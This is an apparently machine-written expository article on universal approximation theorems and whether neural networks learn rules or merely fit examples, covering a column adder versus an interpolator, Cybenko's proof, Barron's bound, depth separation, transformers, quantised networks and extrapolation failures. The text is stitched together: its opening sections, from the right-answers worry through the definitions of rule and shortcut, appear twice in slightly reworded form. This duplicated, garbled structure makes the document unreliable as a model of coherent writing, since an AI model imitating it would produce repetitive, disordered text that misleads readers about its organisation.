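# Universal approximation and rule learning: when neural networks give right answers without the right rule

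## What is the worry about right answers and wrong rules?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Starting in 1989, mathematicians proved the universal approximation theorems, which show that any continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated as closely as desired by some network. Engineers have also trained networks to translate, write programs and do arithmetic, in many cases as well as people or better. Neither the theorems nor these successes show whether a particular network has learned the rule behind its examples or something else that gives the same answers.

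Addition gives a simple example of the problem. Suppose two systems take the same test of two-digit sums and both get every answer right. The column adder uses the method children learn at school. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to reach 85. The interpolator stores many sums but has no procedure for carrying. It has no entry for 47 + 38, so it takes two that it does have, 47 + 37 = 84 and 47 + 39 = 86, and returns the number halfway between them, which is also 85. The midpoint between two neighbours on opposite sides is always exactly right because sums rise evenly as either number rises.

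The examiner now has good evidence that both systems add correctly on problems like those in the test, but the test doesn't show which system is which. The problem 512 + 305 would tell them apart. The column adder gives 817. The interpolator can't give an answer above 198, because it averages remembered sums and the largest of these is 99 + 99 = 198.

*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out that infinitely many algorithms agree with any given one over a finite set of inputs. Every test is finite, so no test can rule out all the rival procedures. A well-chosen test can still rule out many of them. For example, there are roughly 10^200 pairs of hundred-digit numbers, so a system that added such pairs reliably could hardly be looking up neighbouring examples.

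Something like the interpolator does turn up in practice. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to add two numbers between 0 and 99. When they picked the training problems at random, the model scored 100% on the rest. They then withheld the block of 441 problems in which both numbers were between 40 and 60, and trained on everything else, which was still over 95% of all the problems. The model now failed in the middle of the block but did well near its edges. When the block was 10 wide instead of 20, the model scored 100% again. So GPT-2 apparently needed nearby training examples, a weakness the random test had not revealed. It wasn't doing the tidy averaging described above, which would have bridged the gap without error. The experiment covers one old, small model with narrow training.

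### What a network is and what training does to it

Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, defines a network as a function whose output depends on an input and on a list of parameters. The parameters are mostly *weights*, numbers that multiply other numbers. The working parts are *hidden units*. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function, the activation. A common activation is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

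ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Without a bend like the one at zero, a network with any number of layers is equivalent to a single weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show how training works. Give it two numbers a and b, leave out the constant, and let its output be

f(a, b) = max(0, w₁a + w₂b).

With both weights equal to 1, this network adds any two non-negative numbers exactly. Training has to find those weights from examples. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from more or less arbitrary weights, measures the error on the examples (here the squared difference between the output and the correct answer), and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.

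Suppose the weights start at 0.9 and 0.1 and the example is 3 + 3 = 6. The output is 3, which is too low by 3. Raising either weight would help equally because the two inputs are equal. A small step takes the weights to 1.08 and 0.28, and the output rises to 4.08. Large networks are trained the same way, but with billions of weights.

To check whether training worked, engineers test the network on examples they kept out of training. These *held-out* examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so they follow the same *training distribution*, meaning how likely each kind of input is to occur in that data. A high held-out score is therefore evidence against pure memorisation, but it is much weaker evidence of how the network will perform on inputs that are rare or absent in the training distribution.

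### Target function, rule, approximation, shortcut

The *target function* is the mapping from each input to its correct output. For addition, it pairs (47, 38) with 85, (2, 2) with 4, and so on, without specifying how to compute the sums.

A *rule* is a finite procedure or formula that fixes the correct output for every input in a stated domain, including inputs never seen. Column addition is a rule for whole numbers of any length. Counting up from the first number by ones is a different rule for the same target function. Hu and colleagues note that following a rule still takes some memory, since anyone who adds 42 and 57 by columns has to know that 2 + 7 is 9. They count a system as reasoning by rule if the pieces it has to remember form a finite set that a training set of reasonable size can cover. The column adder's table of single-digit sums meets this test, but a store with a separate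 entry for every pair of numbers doesn't, because it would need infinitely many entries.

An *approximation* is a function whose outputs stay within a stated error of the target function on a stated set of inputs. If a network's outputs lie within 0.4 of the true sum for all whole numbers from 0 to 99, rounding makes every answer right, even if the network never outputs an exact sum and is badly wrong past 99. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes error at the worst point from error averaged over the data. A function can have a small average error and still behave poorly on inputs that rarely occur.

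A *shortcut* is a feature or rule that gives right answers on the usual data but is not the one the task was meant to test. For addition, "add each column and never carry" is a shortcut. It works for 42 + 57 and every other problem in which no column adds up to more than 9, but it gives 75 instead of 85 for 47 + 38. Shortcuts can be hard to spot from answers alone, so researchers sometimes ask for the rule as well. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) gives a model reasoning puzzles with all their rules and asks it for both the answer and a list of the rules it used. A right answer with the wrong list counts as a sign of a possible shortcut. It isn't proof, because a model might apply a rule and fail to report it.

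## What is the worry about right answers and wrong rules?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Starting in 1989, mathematicians proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network comes as close to it as desired. These results are called the universal approximation theorems. Engineers have also trained networks to translate, write programs and do arithmetic, in many cases as well as people or better. Neither the theorems nor these successes establish whether a particular network has learned the rule behind its examples or something else that gives the same answers.

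Addition is the simplest example of the problem. Imagine two systems that get every sum right on the same test of two-digit addition. The first, the column adder, uses the method children learn at school. For 47 + 38 it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to reach 85. The second, the interpolator, has a large store of sums but no procedure for carrying. It has no entry for 47 + 38, so it takes two stored sums, 47 + 37 = 84 and 47 + 39 = 86, and returns the number halfway between them, which is also 85. Sums rise evenly as either number rises, so the midpoint between two such neighbours is always exactly right.

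The examiner now has good evidence that both systems add correctly on problems like those in the test, but no evidence about which system is which. Asking for 512 + 305 would tell them apart. The column adder gives 817, but the interpolator can't give an answer above 198, because it averages remembered sums and the largest of those is 99 + 99 = 198.

*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out that infinitely many algorithms agree with any given one over a finite set of inputs. Every test is finite, so no test rules out every rival procedure, but a well-chosen one rules out many. For example, there are roughly 10^200 pairs of hundred-digit numbers, so a system that added such pairs reliably could hardly be looking up neighbours.

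Something like the interpolator occurs in practice. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. When they picked the training problems at random, the model scored 100% on the rest. Then they withheld the block of 441 problems in which both numbers were between 40 and 60, and trained on the remaining 95%. The model failed in the middle of the block and did well near its edges. When the block was 10 wide instead of 20, the model scored 100% again. So GPT-2 apparently needed similar examples close by. It wasn't doing the averaging described above, which would have filled in the block without error. This is one old, small model with narrow training, but testing it on randomly chosen problems had not revealed the weakness.

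### What a network is and what training does to it

Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, defines a network as a function whose output depends on an input and on a list of parameters. The parameters are mostly *weights*, numbers that multiply other numbers. The working parts are *hidden units*. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function, the activation. A common activation is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

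ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The bend at zero matters because, without a bend like it, a network with any number of layers can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show how training works. Give it two numbers a and b, leave out the constant, and let its output be

f(a, b) = max(0, w₁a + w₂b).

With both weights equal to 1, this network adds any two non-negative numbers exactly. Training must find those weights from examples. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from more or less arbitrary weights, measures the error on the examples (here the squared difference between the output and the correct answer), and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

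Say the weights start at 0.9 and 0.1 and the example is 3 + 3 = 6. The output is 3, which is too low by 3. Raising either weight would help equally, because the two inputs are equal. A small step raises the weights to 1.08 and 0.28 and the output to 4.08. Large networks are trained the same way, with billions of weights.

To check whether training worked, engineers test the network on examples they kept out of training. These *held-out* examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so they follow the same *training distribution*, the probabilities with which each kind of input occurs in the training data. A high held-out score is therefore evidence that the network has not simply memorised its training examples, but it is much weaker evidence of how the network will perform on inputs that are rare or absent in the training data.

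### Target function, rule, approximation, shortcut

The *target function* maps each input to its correct output. For addition, it maps (47, 38) to 85 and (2, 2) to 4, but it does not specify how to compute those outputs.

A *rule* is a finite procedure or formula that fixes the correct output for every input in a stated domain, including inputs never seen. Column addition and counting up from the first number by ones are different rules for the same target function, the addition of whole numbers of any length. Hu and colleagues note that following a rule still takes some memory, since adding 42 and 57 by columns requires knowing that 2 + 7 is 9. They count a system as reasoning by rule if the pieces it must remember form a finite set that a training set of reasonable size can cover. The table of single-digit sums used in column addition meets this criterion, but a table with a separate entry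 for every addition problem does not, because it would need infinitely many entries.

An *approximation* is a function whose outputs stay within a stated error of the target function on a stated set of inputs. If a network's outputs lie within 0.4 of the true sum for all whole numbers from 0 to 99, rounding makes every answer right. The network can therefore score perfectly on those inputs even if its outputs before rounding are never exact and it goes badly wrong past 99. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes error at the worst point from error averaged over the data, and a function can have a small average error while being inaccurate on inputs that rarely come up.

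A *shortcut* is a feature or rule that gives right answers on the usual data but is not the one the task's designers meant to test. "Add each column and never carry" is a shortcut for addition. It works when no column adds up to more than 9, as in 42 + 57, but it gives 75 instead of 85 for 47 + 38. Shortcuts can be hard to spot from answers alone, so researchers sometimes ask for the rule as well. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) does this with relational puzzles. The model receives all the rules and has to list the ones it used along with its answer. A right answer with the wrong list counts only as a possible shortcut, since a model might apply a rule and then fail to report it.

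### Four questions in one

When people ask whether a network "can learn" something, they may be asking any of four things:

- Representation: is there some setting of the weights with which the network computes the function?
- Training: will gradient descent on the available examples arrive at such a setting?
- New inputs: does the trained network stay right on inputs outside its training data, and on which ones?
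- Mechanism: by what internal computation does the network turn its input into its output?

Zhao strictly separates representation, training and performance on new data, and the one-unit network shows why. Suppose that every training example adds a number to itself, as in 3 + 3, 8 + 8 and 20 + 20. The network can represent addition with weights of 1 and 1. But training on these examples always changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap of 0.8 between them never closes. Training ends at 1.4 and 0.6, where the error is zero because 1.4a + 0.6a is 2a. The network's answers to held-out problems of the same kind are also correct, since 50 + 50 gives 70 + 30, which is 100. But for 4 + 1 it gives 6.2 instead of 5.

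The training examples didn't distinguish 1.4a + 0.6b from a + b, so the starting weights determined which one the network learned, even though nothing went wrong with the training in the ordinary sense. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) argue in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* that a learning system's behaviour on unseen inputs is "always underdetermined by data" and so also depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions over others. People have such biases too. Psychologists have found that people generalise both by rule and by similarity to remembered examples, so they don't always think like the column adder.

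Even if a system's answers are always right, they don't show how it computes them. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) takes up the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's terms for this. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also do it with the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. For example, column addition and counting up by ones are only weakly equivalent.

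*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) works out a small exact case comparing a loop of four units, each reading the other three, with a chain in which each unit copies the one before. Whatever state the systems start from, the output two steps after the input matches the input with the same probability in both, about 0.578. Yet a standard measure of how far the units work as an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for the loop and zero for the chain. After one step instead of two, the output probabilities differ by as much as 0.477, so a further behavioural test can separate the systems, though someone would have to think of running it.

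The worry also applies to comparisons between models and people. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), some language models learned categories defined by logical rules about as accurately as human participants did. The paper acknowledges that the models may still compute "complex, ineffable functions that approximate the correct classification", without any logical operators inside them.

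Wrong answers are also ambiguous. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that leading language models of 2025 added less accurately as the numbers got longer. This seems to count against their having the rule, but many of the errors were misplaced columns or carrying mistakes, and the carrying mistakes looked largely like independent random slips. A tired person who knows column addition makes similar mistakes. Philosophers and psychologists would say that the person's performance had fallen short of their competence.

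### Two opposed inferences

One optimistic argument is that neural networks can learn any rule because they are universal approximators. According to Landgrebe and Smith (2026) in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, their opponents make a version of this argument: if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Age* (2024), but based it on the fact that deep learning had kept improving with more computing power and data. He wrote that humanity had discovered an algorithm that could learn "any distribution of data", or really the "rules" that produce it (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts Intelligence Age will bring next leap*).

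The argument's weak point is the step from what a network can represent to what it will learn. Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem proves only that the right parameters exist, not that training with finite data will ever find them. The network that settled on weights of 1.4 and 0.6 is a small example of this problem. An optimist can fairly reply that nobody should train an adder only on doubles, and that gradient descent moves the same network's weights toward 1 and 1 when it is trained on varied sums. What large networks learn from varied examples therefore needs to be tested, because a theorem about representation can't settle it.

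The opposite, pessimistic inference is that networks never have a rule because they only approximate. Walid Saba argues for something close to this in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He imagines two agents evaluating 3 * (5 + 2). One has a model of how addition and multiplication work, and the other has a neural network that amounts to a "fuzzy" hashtable, which looks up answers by similarity. The network, he says, will always fail on expressions outside the distribution of its training data. He attributes this failure to the architecture, which he thinks cannot handle symbolic variables, so neither scale nor better data would help.

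This worry has some basis, because one standard way to prove that networks can approximate any continuous function is to cut the input space into small cells and store a value for each. Zhao calls the result "essentially a lookup table", which is a cruder form of interpolation. But training need not produce a network like the one in the proof, and a guarantee that the error can be made as small as desired doesn't imply that some error must remain. For example, the one-unit network with weights of 1 and 1 has no error on non-negative numbers, however large.

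Saba could answer that this example is too easy, because a hidden unit already adds its weighted inputs, so addition is built into the network. A language model receives numbers as strings of symbols and has to line up the digits and carry. It is much harder to say whether training can produce a network that does this for strings of any length. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports no consensus on the broader question of whether language models reason abstractly or rely on memorisation and rules of thumb, and suggests that they probably do a mix of both.

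## What do the universal approximation theorems prove?

The universal approximation theorems are only about which functions neural networks can represent. The first ones, from 1989, cover networks with a single hidden layer, and later work extended them to deep networks, transformers and networks that round their numbers.

### The one-hidden-layer theorem

A network with N hidden units in one layer computes

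G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + α₂σ(w₂·x + θ₂) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + θ_N).

The input x is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. Each unit j has its own weights w_j and constant θ_j, and w_j·x is the weighted sum of its inputs. Every unit uses the same activation σ. The network multiplies each unit's result by an output weight α_j and adds up the products.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, required σ to be continuous and *sigmoidal*, meaning that its output approaches 1 for very large inputs and 0 for very negative ones. He proved the following for any such σ:

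For every continuous function f on [0, 1]ⁿ and every ε > 0, there exist a number of units N and values of α_j, w_j and θ_j such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in [0, 1]ⁿ.

Here f is the target function, and "continuous" means that it has no jumps. ε is the largest error allowed at any point in the cube. The cube is a convenient example of a *compact set*, a closed and bounded region. The theorem puts no condition on G outside the cube.

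The order of "for every" and "there exist" matters. The target f and the permitted error ε come first, so the network may depend on both, but that one network must then be accurate at every x. If x came before the network, the theorem would be trivial, because a constant can match f at any single point. If the network came before ε, its error would have to be below every ε, so it would have to equal f exactly, which is often impossible. As Hutter explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, a sum of smooth units is smooth, so it can't have a sharp corner like the one in |x − ½|. No fixed N works for all targets, either, because a target with more wiggles, or a smaller ε, generally takes more units.

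Although the theorem requires f to be continuous, networks can also approximate a yes-or-no decision that equals 1 inside some region and 0 outside. A continuous network must be wrong somewhere near the border, where the target jumps, but Cybenko showed that the total volume of the points it gets wrong can be as small as desired. If the region includes its own border, the mistakes can also be confined to a thin strip just outside the region.

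### From sigmoids to every activation except polynomials

Ken-ichi Funahashi proved a similar theorem in 1989 using Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves. He required activations to be continuous, bounded and increasing, whereas Cybenko's could go up and down on the way from 0 to 1. In the same year, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White allowed activations that jump, as long as they never decrease and run from 0 to 1. They also extended the result to measurable target functions, which include practically every function anyone can write down. For these targets, the network may be badly wrong on a small share of the inputs.

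Hornik and his colleagues relied on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which applies to families of functions whose sums and products stay in the family. Sutherland's *Universal Approximation* (2025) gives a short version of the argument that starts with exponential units. Multiplying e^(u·x) by e^(v·x) gives e^((u+v)·x), which is another exponential unit, so the product of two such networks is a network of the same kind. The theorem then shows that these networks are universal. The last step replaces each exponential with a sum of sigmoidal units that closely approximates it.

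The ReLU isn't sigmoidal, since it grows without limit. But ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is 0 up to t = 0, rises to 1 at t = 1 and stays there, so two ReLU units can form one sigmoidal unit, and Cybenko's theorem therefore also applies to ReLU networks.

In 1993, Moshe Leshno, Vladimir Lin, Allan Pinkus and Shimon Schocken proved a general condition under which one-hidden-layer networks are universal if and only if their activation is not a polynomial. The theorem covers activations that are continuous apart from isolated jumps and bounded on every bounded interval. Hutter traces the first result of this type to Laurent Schwartz in 1944, more than a decade before the perceptron, an early trainable network.

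It is easy to see why polynomials fail. If σ(t) = t², every unit computes a quadratic, and any sum of quadratics is still at most quadratic. No number of these units can get within 1/32 of x³ everywhere on [0, 1], because no quadratic can. (Extra layers change this, since squaring a square gives a fourth power. Sutherland cites a 2020 result by Patrick Kidger and Terry Lyons that deep, narrow networks can be universal even with polynomial activations.)

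The other direction is more surprising, because Hutter proves it for smooth activations by making the network imitate polynomials. Take two units whose weights differ very slightly, subtract one from the other and divide by the difference in weight. The result is close to a multiple of x. With an exponential activation, for example,

100·e^(0.01x) − 100·e^(0·x)

stays within about 0.005 of x on [0, 1]. The same trick with more units gives x², x³ and every higher power, as long as the activation is not itself a polynomial. Networks can therefore approximate any polynomial, and Karl Weierstrass had already proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. The output weights of 100 and −100 hint at a drawback, which is that closer imitation takes larger and larger weights that nearly cancel.

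### Cybenko's proof by contradiction

Cybenko's proof, by contrast, does not construct a network. He considered the collection of all functions that one-hidden-layer networks, with any N and any weights, can compute or approximate as closely as desired. Adding two of these functions, or multiplying one by a number, gives another function in the collection. In this respect the collection is like a plane through the origin in ordinary space.

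Suppose that some continuous function is missing from it. A plane doesn't fill three-dimensional space, so there is an arrow perpendicular to every direction in the plane. Similarly, the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees a linear measurement of functions that gives 0 for every network but not for every continuous function. By the Riesz representation theorem, this measurement corresponds to positive and negative mass spread over the cube. A function's measurement is found by multiplying its value at each point by the mass there and adding everything up.

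The rest of the proof shows that no such spread of mass can exist. The measurement gives 0 for every unit σ(w·x + θ). Increasing w and θ by the same factor makes the unit steeper, until it is practically a switch that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. So the mass on either side of any flat boundary adds up to 0. The slab between two parallel boundaries must then also have a total mass of 0, and we can combine many thin slabs to build a wave of any frequency in any direction. The measurement therefore gives 0 for every wave. This is only possible if there is no mass at all, so the measurement gives 0 for everything. That contradicts how it was chosen, so no continuous function is missing.

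The published proof contained a mistake in the step from flat boundaries to waves, but the theorem did not have to change. Cybenko (1992) published a correction, also titled *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function*, in which he thanked Raymond Melton for finding the mistake and supplying a valid argument.

A proof like this does not specify N or the weights. Cybenko stated his result on the condition that there is no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

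### Building x² out of straight pieces

For a simple target one can find the weights by hand. Take f(x) = x² on [0, 1], cut the interval into 10 equal parts of width h = 0.1, and draw a straight line between the points where the curve meets the edges of each part. The slopes of these lines are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9. Each slope is 0.2 more than the last, and a ReLU unit is exactly what adds a fixed amount of slope from some point onward. So the following network of ten units draws the whole line:

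G(x) = 0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.9)

At x = 0.3 only the first three units contribute, and they give 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.09, which is exactly 0.3². At x = 0.25 the same three units give 0.025 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.065, but 0.25² is 0.0625, so the error is 0.0025.

That turns out to be the largest error anywhere in the interval. Let a piece start at a, and let t be the distance from a to x. The straight line has height a² + (2a + h)t and the curve has height a² + 2at + t². Subtracting gives

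error = ht − t² = t(h − t).

This is zero at both ends of the piece and largest in the middle, at t = h/2, where it equals h²/4. With h = 0.1, that is 0.0025. The error does not depend on the starting point a, so every piece has the same maximum error, however steep the curve is there.

An error of at most one millionth requires h²/4 = 0.000001, so h = 0.002, which takes 500 pieces and 500 units. Lowering the whole line so that its largest errors above and below the curve are equal would reduce this to 354. Either way, making the error 100 times smaller takes only ten times as many pieces.

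The number of units needed depends heavily on the activation function. Sutherland gives a similar construction with threshold units, which output 0 below some point and 1 above it, so the network's output is a staircase. If the target's slope never exceeds M, M/ε steps are enough to keep the error within ε. The slope of x² reaches 2, so this construction uses 800 units instead of ten for an error of 0.0025, and two million for an error of one in a million.

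### What accuracy costs in many dimensions

With d inputs, the straight pieces become cells in a d-dimensional grid. If the target's curvature is bounded, the error in a cell is still proportional to h². An error of ε therefore requires h to be proportional to √ε, and the number of cells, (1/h)^d, grows as ε^(−d/2). If an error of one millionth takes 500 pieces along each direction, two inputs take 250,000 cells, three take 125 million, and ten take about 10²⁷. Zhao calculates that the count grows faster, as ε^(−d), when the target's slope is limited but its curvature is not. This exponential growth with d is called the "curse of dimensionality". Sutherland points out that better proofs can't remove it for arbitrary continuous functions, because such a function can behave differently in every cell.

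Many functions have more structure than that. One example is the sum of the squares of ten inputs. A network can approximate each square separately, to within one ten-millionth, and add up the results. That takes 1,582 units per input, or 15,820 in total, to get within a millionth of the right answer. The grid count of 10²⁷ is for a method that doesn't use the fact that the function is a sum.

Andrew Barron (1993) found a much larger class of functions that escape the grid. Break the target f into waves, and let |f̂(ω)| be the strength of the wave with frequency ω. Weight each strength by how fast its wave oscillates, and add them all up:

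B(f) = ∫ ‖ω‖ |f̂(ω)| dω

As Zhao presents the theorem, if B(f) is finite, then for every k some network with k hidden units has an average squared error of at most C·B(f)²/k, where C depends on the region and on some conventions. The dimension d no longer appears as an exponent. The proof writes f as an average over infinitely many hidden units, then draws k of them at random. The error shrinks as k grows for the same reason that a bigger opinion poll is more accurate. Since the random draws meet the bound on average, at least one draw must meet it.

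Barron's rate and the grid's have equal exponents at four dimensions, so Barron's is better only above that. It requires a number of units proportional to 1/ε² for a typical error of ε. An error of one in a million therefore takes around 10¹² units if the constants are near 1, which is far fewer than the grid's 10²⁷ for ten inputs but far more than its 500 for one. Barron's rate also limits the average error, while the grid limits the worst one. The constants matter too, since doubling the frequency of a wave doubles its B and so quadruples the number of units in the bound. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on this literature, cautions that B(f) can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs. It grows slowly for some functions, and Zhao mentions bell-shaped Gaussians, for which it can grow only as fast as √d.

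### Functions that need depth

All the networks so far have had one hidden layer. Extra layers can make a huge difference because each one can bend a line that earlier layers have already bent. Take this function, which two ReLU units compute on [0, 1]:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The output of a two-unit network can rise from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and fall back to 0, like a tent. Feeding that output into a second copy of the network gives two tents side by side, made of four straight pieces. With n copies in a row, the full network has 2n units and computes a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ pieces. Twenty copies, or 40 units, give over a million pieces.

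A single hidden layer needs far more units to do this. The sawtooth goes from 0 to 1 or back on each of its 2ⁿ pieces. Any continuous function that stays less than ½ away from it must therefore cross the height ½ at least 2ⁿ times, and each straight piece of that function can cross it only once. On one input, a single layer of m ReLU units produces at most m + 1 straight pieces, so it needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 units. Approximating the 40-unit, twenty-layer network this closely with one layer therefore takes more than a million units.

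Matus Telgarsky (2016) used this kind of sawtooth to prove a more general theorem. For every whole number k, a network with about k layers needs at least on the order of 2^k units to approximate certain networks with about k³ layers and a fixed number of units per layer.

The sawtooth is useful for ordinary functions as well. Write T₂ for T applied twice, T₃ for T applied three times, and so on. Then

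x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − T₃(x)/64 − …

Stopping this sum after m sawtooth terms gives exactly the same line as the construction above with 2^m pieces. Nine terms give 512 pieces and an error just under one millionth. A network can compute this sum with 26 units in nine layers, while the one-layer version needed 500 units. Dmitry Yarotsky introduced this construction in 2017.

It is less clear how much results like Telgarsky's tell us about the functions people want networks to compute. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* lists many theorems of this type and concludes that most are about functions too specialised to be realistic. Most of these functions can be computed in steps, with each step using the result of the last. The essay's everyday example is adding a long list of numbers, which only requires adding two numbers repeatedly. This makes it plausible that depth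 helps with real tasks, but only on the assumption that those tasks have a similar structure, which no theorem establishes.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which take a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each piece of text. In a step called self-attention, the model compares each position with every position, turns the comparisons into positive shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to mix information from all positions. An ordinary network then processes the result, and the model repeats both steps many times.

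Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved in 2020 that transformers are universal too. For any continuous function from sequences to sequences, with a fixed length and bounded entries, some transformer approximates it, with the error averaged over the inputs. The model must receive information about position. Without it, shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way, so the model couldn't tell 47 from 74. A theorem of this kind covers addition of numbers with up to ten digits, or up to a thousand, but because it fixes the sequence length, each limit may require a different transformer.

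In *Expressivity of deep neural networks*, Li and Kutyniok give another explanation for why transformers are so flexible. When each position gives nearly all its attention to one other position, several attention units side by side approximate a convolution, an older kind of layer that slides the same small filter along its input. Researchers can then use results about convolutional networks to derive results about transformers.

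### Networks that round

The classical proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, Hwang, Park and Park (2024) studied quantised networks, which save memory and computation by using only coarse, evenly spaced numbers. The inputs and outputs come from a finite set of these numbers, and the network rounds after every step. Some error is therefore unavoidable, so they call a type of network universal if it can get within ε of that unavoidable error at every input. For a small enough ε, this means giving the correctly rounded answer every time.

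ReLU, the usual sigmoid and several other popular activations are provably universal in this sense, even if every weight is either 1 or −1. But the 1993 condition no longer separates the activations that work from those that don't. Some non-polynomial activations fail because sums of their rounded outputs reach only about every fifth available number, whatever the weights. The identity function σ(x) = x, which can produce only straight lines in exact arithmetic, works here because rounding supplies the non-linearity.

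Hwang and colleagues prove universality by building a detector for each small box of inputs and attaching an answer to it. The resulting network is again a lookup table. They also show that rounding the weights of an exact network can cause large errors, so the classical theorems don't establish universality for quantised networks.

### One network for every function

In Cybenko's theorem, the network depends on the target function f. In *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2025) instead constructed, for each number of inputs d, a single ReLU network that works for every target. The network receives the input x, a code that describes f, and the permitted error ε, and is then applied repeatedly to its own output. For every f and ε, there is a number of repetitions T after which the answer is within ε of f(x) for every x in the cube.

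The information about f is now in the input instead of the weights, much as a computer can run different programs on the same circuits. If a conventional computer can calculate f in polynomial time, then T, the number of repetitions, is correspondingly small. Researchers had known since the 1990s that a network repeatedly fed its own output can simulate any computer program, but only if the inputs are already suitably encoded. The hard part of the new proof was getting the network to accept any real number x without that encoding.

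The theorem even covers functions that no program can compute. The code for such a function is a single real number with infinitely many digits, which no algorithm can produce and no machine can store. For functions with a finite code, the result comes closer than the older theorems to describing a network that follows a rule, because the network carries out a finite description it is given. Someone still has to write that description, and Bournez and colleagues do not claim that their construction helps with training.

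### Polynomials and lookup tables are universal too

Universality is common. Polynomials have it, as Weierstrass proved about a century before Cybenko, and so do sums of sines and cosines. Decision trees, which sort inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions and give a stored answer at the end, are also universal, though Sutherland remarks that people don't often say they "can do anything". *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* gives lookup tables as another example.

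Universal approximation is common partly because it permits any amount of storage. Hutter calculates, from a 1988 result by Eric Baum, that 360 hidden units are enough to classify all 70,000 images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, without error. The calculation uses only the number of images, pixels and classes, so it would also give 360 if the labels were random.

Universality therefore can't explain why neural networks succeed at translation or programming when polynomials and lookup tables don't. These families differ in which functions they can represent with relatively few parameters. A polynomial represents x² exactly with one term, while a ReLU network can only approximate it, however many units it has. Two ReLU units compute |x − ½| exactly, but a polynomial needs a degree of around 140 to get within a thousandth of it everywhere on [0, 1]. Explaining why networks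 do well requires knowing which functions real tasks involve and why networks can represent those functions with relatively few parameters.

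## What do the theorems leave open about learning a rule?

The universal approximation theorems guarantee accuracy only on a bounded region, but a rule such as squaring or addition applies to numbers of any size. This is one reason the theorems don't show that a neural network can learn every rule.

### Outside the bounded region

The ten-unit network for x² is never off by more than 0.0025 on [0, 1]. After its last bend, at 0.9, it continues in a straight line with a slope of 1.9, so

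G(10) = 1 + 1.9 × 9 = 18.1,

but 10² is 100. More units inside the interval barely help. With 500 pieces the answer at 10 is still only 18.98.

Accuracy on [0, 1] doesn't determine how a network goes wrong elsewhere. The nine-layer sawtooth network and the one-layer network with 512 pieces compute exactly the same function on [0, 1], but at 10, where the correct answer is 100, the deep one gives 14.5 and the shallow one 18.98. Adding an eleventh unit, 9.1·ReLU(x − 1), to the ten-unit network changes nothing on [0, 1] and makes its answer at 10 exactly 100, but its answer at 20 is then 210 instead of 400.

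These networks are built by hand, so they don't show what training would do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks trained by gradient descent. *Extrapolation* means giving outputs for inputs outside the region covered by the training data. The output of every ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line in any direction, because the network has only finitely many bends. Xu and colleagues proved that as the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the distance it takes to get within ε of that constant is proportional to 1/ε.

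The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer and infinitely many units, trained in infinitely small steps. But in experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines accounted for over 99% of the variation in the outputs beyond the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots.

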